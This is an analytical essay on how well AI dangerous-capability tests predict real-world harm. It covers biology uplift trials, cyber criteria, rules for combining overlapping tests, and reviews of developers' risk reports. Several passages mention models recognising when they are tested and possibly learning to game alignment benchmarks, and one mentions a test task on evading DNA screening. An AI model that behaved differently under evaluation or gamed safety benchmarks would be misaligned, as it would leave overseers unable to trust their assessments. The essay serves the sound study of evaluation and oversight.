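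The cyber comparisons rest on fewer models than that. AISI compared the lags of two open-weight models, and CAISI's table of scores covers five models. A study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the specific part of a cyber test and an outside criterion. Researchers could reach that number by including older models, but most of those would fail at the first few steps of a cyber range, so their scores would be almost no help in measuring what the range adds at the frontier.

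## What real-world outcome can the tests be checked against?

The criterion is the hardest part of the calculation to supply, because the harms that matter most are very rare. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people, some with a strong forecasting record and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. The survey asked how likely it was that people would cause, by attack or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, a rate that would produce about one such outbreak every 330 years.

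Even an actual attack might not reveal whether AI had mattered. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, uplift trials in real laboratories, and incidents and near misses. It points out that the first people to succeed would probably be those who could almost have managed without AI, so it would be hard to prove that AI made the difference. Of the evidence researchers can obtain in advance, uplift trials are therefore the best substitute for the real-world outcome.

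### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues chose them for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including VCT.

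The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to request. The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing all three of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, which together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

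Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

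Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is probably the most useful single figure from the trial, because the main outcome depends on only nine successes. However, the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

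The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest uplift a safety study should be designed to detect. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval is about half that.

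The result surprised most of the people in the survey. Their median forecasts were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the groups were small. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

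Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded in a future trial. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This is a rare attempt to quantify the link between a trial result and a catastrophe, but it relies entirely on the forecasters' judgement.

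### A larger effect on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from many of the same models. Its participants did all their work on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, were each assigned to work either with AI or without it, and typically completed one long task. The eight task sets included VCT and LAB-Bench, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

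In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat the experts, who had used the internet but not AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the large multiple starts from a low base.

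The two multipliers, 4.16 and 1.42, are not directly comparable because the largest possible multiplier depends on how many people succeed without AI. The success rate could rise twentyfold on a task that 5% of people complete without AI, but by a factor of no more than 1.8 on cell culture, which 55.3% completed without it. Comparisons of uplift across tasks should therefore use odds or differences in success rates as well as ratios.

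A more serious problem for validation is that Zhang and colleagues measured outcomes with the benchmarks themselves. If a model answers VCT questions well, a novice who copies its answers will also do well on VCT. The study therefore tests whether people can extract what a model knows. Often they could not do so fully, since models alone frequently outscored the novices using them. That is useful to know about one step between a model and an attack, but it can't show that VCT predicts anything outside VCT.

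The two studies are good evidence that high scores on written biology tests did not guarantee a large benefit in the laboratory in mid-2025, but they do not show that the tests lack predictive validity. Suppose three generations of models score 30, 60 and 90 on a test, and 5%, 7% and 9% of novices succeed with them. The success rate rises by only two percentage points with each generation, but the validity coefficient is 1. Neither study can provide a validity coefficient, because both let people use a mixture of models.

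Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that it mattered to see a technique demonstrated. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

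One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together. The same model could therefore produce more uplift in 2027 than in 2025, once people have had more practice or someone has built better tools around it. A validity coefficient estimated from trials several years apart would mix these changes with differences between models.

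### Smaller trials and laboratory checks

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favourable result for AI but had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) asked employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 26% of the time.

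The later results are hard to interpret because each person had a second attempt and specialists helped those who were stuck. Four of the five people in the AI group eventually succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three successes in the control group, but the ones they describe add up to two. They argue that because people and tasks vary so much, such trials should record in detail how people succeed or fail instead of aiming for statistical significance. That is reasonable advice for finding out how uplift happens, but it is less helpful for estimating incremental validity, which requires comparable numbers for many models.

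Developers' system cards also report trials with experts. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, in which those using AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. An earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported that experts using the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it on a virus-reconstruction task. These trials assessed written protocols, and graders judged that even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial were not fully workable.

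Trials reported in system cards could supply outcomes for different models, but only if developers keep the task, participants and scoring the same from one card to the next. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies use incompatible methods, so the results can't simply be treated as one outcome measure. There also appears to be no published trial of how AI assistance affects physical laboratory work by trained biologists, who may be closer than novices to being able to cause harm.

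Another way to check a test is to carry out a model's answers in a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) did this for one of its three tasks, where a model writes a program for a robot that moves liquids and assembles DNA. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the robot's deck and the kit's instructions, then ran the programs it wrote. When a program failed to load, the assistant passed the error message back to the model but made no corrections. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which Liu and colleagues confirmed by sequencing.

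The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the benchmark's simulator, probably because it did not always test its program thoroughly in the simulator. A low score on that task could therefore understate what a model can do with a patient assistant. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. A stronger check would also run programs from models with low scores, because the test has predictive validity only if those programs fail more often. The result does not carry over to the benchmark's other tasks. One of them involves evading DNA screening, as does the task that Anthropic intends to drop.

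The evidence from the second half of 2026 consists mostly of new tests and arguments about the old trial. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cites the studies by Hong and Zhang and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. According to Turner, a simulated laboratory workflow in OpenAI's latest system card required the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check its work. These tests resemble laboratory work more closely than a quiz does, but they add to the battery without providing a real-world outcome to check it against. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

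### Why one trial is not enough

Incremental validity is measured across a set of models, but Hong and colleagues' trial provides only one outcome for a whole group of them. In the invented example of eight models, the photograph test improved the forecast because the number of successful novices differed from model to model. If the table had given a single figure for all eight models, no regression could have been run and no test could have shown any validity.

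Splitting Hong and colleagues' data by model would not solve the problem. Participants could switch between models whenever they liked or use several at once, and more capable people may have chosen better models. GPT-5 also became available only on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Even a clean split would have had a restricted range, since all the models had high benchmark scores.

A trial designed for validation would randomly assign each participant to one model. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model for existing participants to use is straightforward. The number of models required is much harder to reach. To detect a gain in R-squared from one new test, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

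n = 7.85 × (1 − R²) / gain

models, where R² is the share of variance explained by the full battery, including the new test. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The numbers below assume that the full battery explains half the variance, and allow for the few extra cases that a regression uses up.

| Gain in R-squared from the new test | Models with known outcomes needed |
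|---|---|
| 0.10 | About 40 |
| 0.05 | About 80 |
| 0.02 | About 200 |
| 0.01 | About 400 |

In the earlier example, two tests that correlated at 0.79 together explained 0.375 of the variance, of which the second test added 0.015. By the same formula, a study would need about 330 models to detect that gain. There may never be 330 models that are both relevant to a current decision and worth testing on people.

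These figures assume that the study measures each outcome without error, but a trial only estimates each model's success rate. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed with the average model, and that the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models. The observed rates would then have a reliability of about 0.84 with 77 novices per model and about 0.57 with 20. Unreliability reduces the variance that the battery can explain and the gain from the new test by the same proportion, so detecting a true gain of 0.05 would take about 110 models with 77 novices each, or about 200 models with 20 novices each.

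The second design needs more models but fewer people, about 4,000 novices compared with 8,500. Spreading participants over many models is therefore better for validating tests than measuring a few models precisely. Hong and colleagues needed the opposite because they wanted a precise estimate of the effect of AI in general. Counting the steps each person completes would also help, because a pass-or-fail outcome treats someone who fails at the last step like someone who never started.

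Time is another constraint. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. If each trial included five models, collecting 80 outcomes would take eight years. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, so most of the 80 models would be long obsolete by the end. Several would also come from the same developers and resemble each other, and so provide less information than 80 independent cases.

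Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of measured uplift on benchmark scores, which developers could use to forecast a new model's uplift and decide whether the model needs its own trial. Fitting that regression with and without a benchmark would estimate the benchmark's incremental validity. But their preferred measure of uplift, performance with AI divided by performance without it, is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. They treat this as a useful warning that the model has made something newly possible, but a regression can't be fitted to infinite values, so the difference in success rates would be a safer measure.

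They also suggest that harmless stand-in tasks should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R-squared above 0.25. This is a sensible minimum but a low one, because at 0.25 the typical forecast error is only 13% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes a cheaper route, looking for "correlates of uplift", which are test results that would track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is something easy to measure in the blood, such as an antibody level, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would record in detail how participants in a trial used AI, identify where its advice helped or misled them, and find or write test questions that cover the same points. They could then put those questions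 to every new model without repeating the trial.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) took a first step in November by examining the transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17. This choice requires only sequence analysis, so a model could in principle make it perfectly.

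In the original analysis, choosing the right pieces looked like a minor obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of these requests included the correct pieces. Only 12 people made the correct DNA, which suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had combined the wrong pieces and four more had used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

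If all 60 had started correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the DNA instead of 12. The figure of 25 is probably an overestimate, since people who got the first step right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues on other grounds that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

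A question set on choosing DNA pieces is a promising correlate because wrong advice makes success at the next step impossible. It also makes better use of a single trial, since the quality of advice varies between participants. But that variation isn't random, because a participant who asks clearer questions may both receive better advice and work more carefully. The correlation between advice and success would then exaggerate the effect of the advice. Randomly assigning participants to stronger and weaker models would separate the effect of the advice from that of the participant's own care.

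Doctors have long used such substitutes, which they call surrogate endpoints. They may accept a drug because it lowers blood pressure, for example, without waiting to count strokes. A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome and still mislead. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats were a known predictor of death, but patients who took two of the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

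The statistician Ross Prentice set out strict conditions for a surrogate in 1989. It must predict the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. The second condition means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received should not improve the prediction. In AI testing, the model takes the place of the treatment, so a test would meet this condition if two models with the same score always gave the same uplift, however else they differed.

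If one test met Prentice's second condition perfectly, other tests could add incremental validity only by averaging out measurement error. If an added test contributes new information beyond that, the existing tests are an incomplete surrogate. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about equally on narrow cyber tasks but performed differently on a simulated network, which suggests that the narrow tasks are an incomplete surrogate even for the simulation, which is only a stand-in for the real-world outcome.

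A surrogate for uplift would also have to keep predicting uplift once it is used for decisions. SecureBio warns that such use gives developers an incentive to change the score without changing the underlying ability. It also warns that usefulness can jump once a capability passes some level, as happened with coding agents. A regression fitted to models below that level would miss the jump, possibly when the forecast mattered most. New laboratory trials would therefore still be needed, at least to check whether the old relationship holds.

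### Cyber incidents and newly found flaws

Cyber security appears to offer a better criterion because attacks happen constantly and software flaws are public once someone reports them, but attacks are hard to attribute to models. Investigators rarely know which model an attacker used, if any, and a skilled attacker may use several. The number of attacks also depends on how many people have access to a model, how closely its developer monitors them and how well potential victims defend themselves. A weak model with a hundred million users could be involved in more incidents than a strong one available only to selected companies. A correlation between test scores and incidents would therefore partly reflect developers' release policies.

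Counts of newly found vulnerabilities have a similar problem, since a rise like the one in May 2026 may reflect more spending on finding them. Defenders also find and repair flaws, so a higher count can accompany lower risk.

A controlled search for software flaws would be a more useful criterion. Evaluators could give each model the same real software, tools and computing budget, and count the previously unknown flaws that the software's maintainers confirm. This would produce a separate outcome for each model without recruiting novices, so a sample of 80 models would be less unrealistic than in biology. The maintainers' confirmation is essential because models can report flaws that aren't real, as Mythos Preview did four times with the curl project.

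Such counts would still be noisy. If a model would find five flaws on average, chance alone would spread its count between about two and nine. Most older models would find none, so few of the 80 cases would be informative. The order of testing would also matter, because once the first model's discoveries are public, later models could learn about them from their training data. Evaluators would have to keep the findings private until they had tested every model, which conflicts with the duty to get dangerous flaws fixed quickly.

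The count of flaws would also leave out much of what makes an attack harmful. An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, reach a system that still contains it and avoid detection for long enough to do damage. Results from a cyber range might therefore greatly improve a forecast of whether a model could shut down a hospital, even if they add nothing to a forecast of how many flaws it finds.

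## How does adding tests change a safety decision?

A developer has to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards long before anyone could collect outcomes for 80 models. The decision is normally yes or no, so a better forecast matters only if it changes the answer. How often an extra test changes the decision depends on how the developer combines the results and whether the tests are wrong about the same models.

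### Three rules for ten tests

Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a model, and each test raises an alarm if the model scores above a cut-off. Each test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models (its detection rate) and for 5% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). The developer could strengthen the safeguards if any test raises an alarm, only if all ten do, or if a weighted total of the ten scores is high enough.

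Under the "any" rule, a safe model avoids extra safeguards only if all ten tests clear it. If the tests err independently, the chance of this is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%, so the developer gets a false alarm for 40% of safe models. If the tests are identical, they all raise false alarms for the same safe models, and the rate stays at 5%. The "all" rule instead misses dangerous models, because it requires extra safeguards only if every test flags the model. With independent errors, the chance that all ten tests flag a dangerous model is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%.

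| Errors of the ten tests | "Any" rule: false alarms | "Any" rule: detection | "All" rule: false alarms | "All" rule: detection | Weighted total: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| Correlated at 0.79 | 16% | 95% | 0.6% | 56% | 87% |
| Identical | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 80% |

The middle row assumes that within each group of models, safe and dangerous, scores are normally distributed and the tests correlate at 0.79. For the last column, the developer weights the tests equally and sets the cut-off so that 5% of safe models exceed it.

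The weighted total makes the best use of the ten tests here, but when they correlate at 0.79, it raises detection only from 80% to 87%. Correlation limits the validity of a battery of similar tests in the same way. A total also lets low scores on some tests cancel out high scores on others. If one capability is enough to cause serious harm, nine low scores could hide it, so the "any" rule is safer.

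The "all" rule makes most sense when the tests cover steps that every attack requires, because an attacker who cannot manage one of those steps, and gets no useful help with it, will fail. AI companies long relied on an informal version of this argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explains that developers implicitly used low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models, since a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help create a weapon. The argument no longer applied once models did well on the quizzes.

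A developer that misjudges how much its tests overlap can miss many dangerous models. To keep false alarms under the "any" rule to at most 5%, a developer with ten tests could raise every cut-off. If it assumes the tests' errors are independent, it has to reduce each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, which lowers each test's detection rate to 47%. Ten independent tests would together still detect 99.8% of dangerous models, but ten duplicates would miss more than half.

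This calculation requires the correlation between tests among equally dangerous models, so a developer cannot simply use correlations from a leaderboard. Two tests that both detect danger will agree across a mixed group of models even if their errors are unrelated. In a group that is half safe and half dangerous, the alarms from two of the tests above would correlate at 0.58 even with fully independent errors. The correlation among equally dangerous models is probably lower than the correlation across all models, but nobody can measure it directly without knowing which models are dangerous.

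### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after a test result. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the model is dangerous / chance of the result if it is safe)

Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability of danger, or odds of 1 to 9. A test raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. An alarm from a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, multiplies the odds by five again and raises the probability to 74%. If the second test is a duplicate of the first, its alarm was certain after the first alarm, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 36%. A developer who treated the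 duplicate as independent would count the same evidence twice and wrongly arrive at 74%.

Most pairs of tests fall between these cases. The multiplier for another alarm depends only on how the new test performs on models that have already set off the existing one. If the new test raises an alarm for 70% of the dangerous models in that group and 35% of the safe ones, its alarm doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, raising the probability from 36% to 53%.

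Double counting is more worrying when the results are reassuring, because the developer may then release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Five reassuring results that each halve the odds of danger would reduce a 10% probability to 0.35% if their errors were independent. If the last four only repeated the first, the probability would still be 5.3%.

Tests on different subjects can share errors too. If the evaluators give a model poor tools or too little time, its scores may be too low on every task in the battery. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies in the model's behaviour, because awareness of being tested could weaken the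 results. Adding more tests that the model can recognise would do little to fix this.

### When a valid test is worth nothing

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser brought decision theory into psychological testing with *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957, expanded in 1965). They argued that a test's value is how much it improves decisions over the best ones people could make without it. Sechrest's later requirement uses the same baseline, but Cronbach and Gleser measured improvement by outcomes rather than accuracy.

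In hiring, the two measures are closely related. When an employer hires a fixed share of a large pool of applicants, the gain in performance over random hiring is proportional to the correlation between forecast and performance. In the earlier example of two tests that correlate at 0.79, adding the second test raised the forecast's correlation with performance from 0.600 to 0.612, which would increase the gain by 2%. But when a developer is deciding about one model, a small improvement in the forecast may not change the decision.

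The value of information from a test is the expected loss from the best decision made without the test, minus the expected loss from the best decision made with its result. Subtracting the money and staff time spent on the test gives its net value. If the developer would make the same decision after every possible result, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however valid it is.

For example, suppose that leaving a dangerous model without stronger safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, adding unnecessary safeguards to a safe model causes a loss of 5, and a correct decision causes no loss. Adding stronger safeguards has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. At a starting probability of 10%, the developer should add them even without running any test, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 units.

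The test from the previous example, which detects 50% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 10% of safe ones, would not change this decision. An alarm raises the probability of danger to 36%, and a clear result lowers it only to 5.8%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards either way.

| Tests available | Best rule | Expected cost | Value of the tests |
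|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always add safeguards | 4.5 | – |
| One test with 50% detection | Always add safeguards | 4.5 | 0 |
| Two duplicates of that test | Always add safeguards | 4.5 | 0 |
| Two such tests with independent errors | Add safeguards unless both are clear | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| One test with 80% detection and 5% false alarms | Add safeguards if it raises an alarm | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Two tests that are each worth nothing alone can be valuable together, but only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Two clear results with independent errors lower the probability of danger to 3.3%, which is below the 4.8% at which safeguards become worthwhile. A developer that assessed each test separately would reject both.

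The answer also depends heavily on how much harm a missed danger would do. If that harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, stronger safeguards would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 0.5%. Even the best test in the table would then be worth nothing alone, because a clear result would leave a probability of 2.3%, which would still justify the safeguards. Clear results from two such tests with independent errors would only just justify leaving the safeguards off. Developers have sometimes acted on this kind of reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring them.

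Safety benchmarks offer little help in setting these costs. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them, covering harms from bias to misuse, and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. A developer can choose the costs itself, but it should then at least check whether a tenfold change in them would change its decision.

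Saturated tests often add nothing to a release decision, since the developer knows in advance that the score will be high. Anthropic skipped some uplift trials on the grounds that they were unlikely to change the risk assessment, which is an informal judgement about the value of information. But if the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of a surprise, like SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra and DNA screening, can justify a test.

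### How company policies combine results

The safety policies of the leading developers define capability thresholds mostly in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions for cyber attacks in force in January. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's threshold, which it has since replaced, was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks.

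OpenAI's definition is an "any" rule for capabilities, because either one is sufficient, but not for tests. Several benchmarks may bear on whether a model can automate a whole operation, and the definition does not specify how many must indicate that it can, or what to do if they disagree.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI can then investigate further, for example through expert red teaming, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence. The company's latest system card labels some biology tests as informational, which shows which tests count towards the decision but not how much each one counts.

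Google DeepMind also uses stages. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", set to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. That year, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

When a follow-up test can only clear models that the screening test flagged, the procedure becomes an "all" rule, in which a model is treated as dangerous only if both tests raise an alarm. If each test detects 80% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, the procedure detects only 64%. Google DeepMind intends to set its alert threshold low, which is a sensible way to limit this loss. The company can tolerate many false alarms in screening as long as the follow-up is good at clearing safe models.

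Anthropic now relies less on scores alone. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that goes beyond the capability assessments in its system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August argues that the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) is low, and supports this with eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". It rests on four arguments:

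| Basis of the argument | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Four moderately strong arguments can together make a very strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose the starting probability is 20% and each argument divides the odds by three. The four would reduce the probability to 0.3% if they were independent, but only to 7.7% if they all relied on the same evidence. These four probably fall somewhere in between. Confidence in earlier models presumably comes partly from earlier alignment assessments, and if those assessments missed something, the latest one may have missed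 it too.

None of the three companies' policies appears to contain a rule for discounting overlapping tests. The people who weigh the evidence may discount overlap informally, which might work better than a formula with badly estimated correlations, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game alignment benchmarks.

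It is also unclear what a test result commits a company to do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may lead to better decisions in unforeseen cases, but it makes the value of a test harder to calculate, because nobody knows in advance which results would change what the company does.

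### What a low-risk judgement rested on

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Most of the reassurance therefore came from evidence of limited capabilities, which will weaken as models improve.

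They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. A clear result is less reassuring when the test's detection rate is low. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, a clear result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.3%. With a detection rate of 30%, it lowers the probability only to 7.6%.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's agreement is still not an independent test of the models, because misleading evidence from Anthropic could have misled both organisations in the same way.

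New evidence had mattered more in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

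METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. By Cronbach and Gleser's standard, this later evidence was valuable because it changed METR's conclusion. The survey contributed little, even though its questions were directly about the risk.

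Tests can lose their ability to rule out danger within months. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the results. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying also on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. The model's failures were also informative, as it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

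How much an extra test helps depends on the decision being made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An extra test of research ability could therefore help a great deal in deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold, but very little in deciding whether they were about to cause a catastrophe.

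METR had extensive access to non-public data for that review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can learn METR's conclusions, but they cannot work out how much the evidence behind them overlaps.

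### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose making such judgements explicit for cyber risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, such as a model's skill at writing exploits and its score on a benchmark. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends only on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. When evidence about one quantity arrives, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of all the others.

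The network's arrows account for overlap between tests. Suppose two exploit benchmarks measure the same skill, which 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones have. Each benchmark raises an alarm for 90% of the models with the skill and 10% of those without it. If the probability that a model is dangerous starts at 10%, an alarm from one benchmark raises it to 34%, and alarms from both raise it to 47%. A developer who treated the alarms as independent would calculate 70%.

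In this network, adding more exploit benchmarks could never raise the probability above 50%, because even if the developer were certain that the model had the skill, the developer would still not know whether the model could cause serious harm. Getting past 50% would require evidence about something else, such as whether the model can move through a company's network after breaking in.

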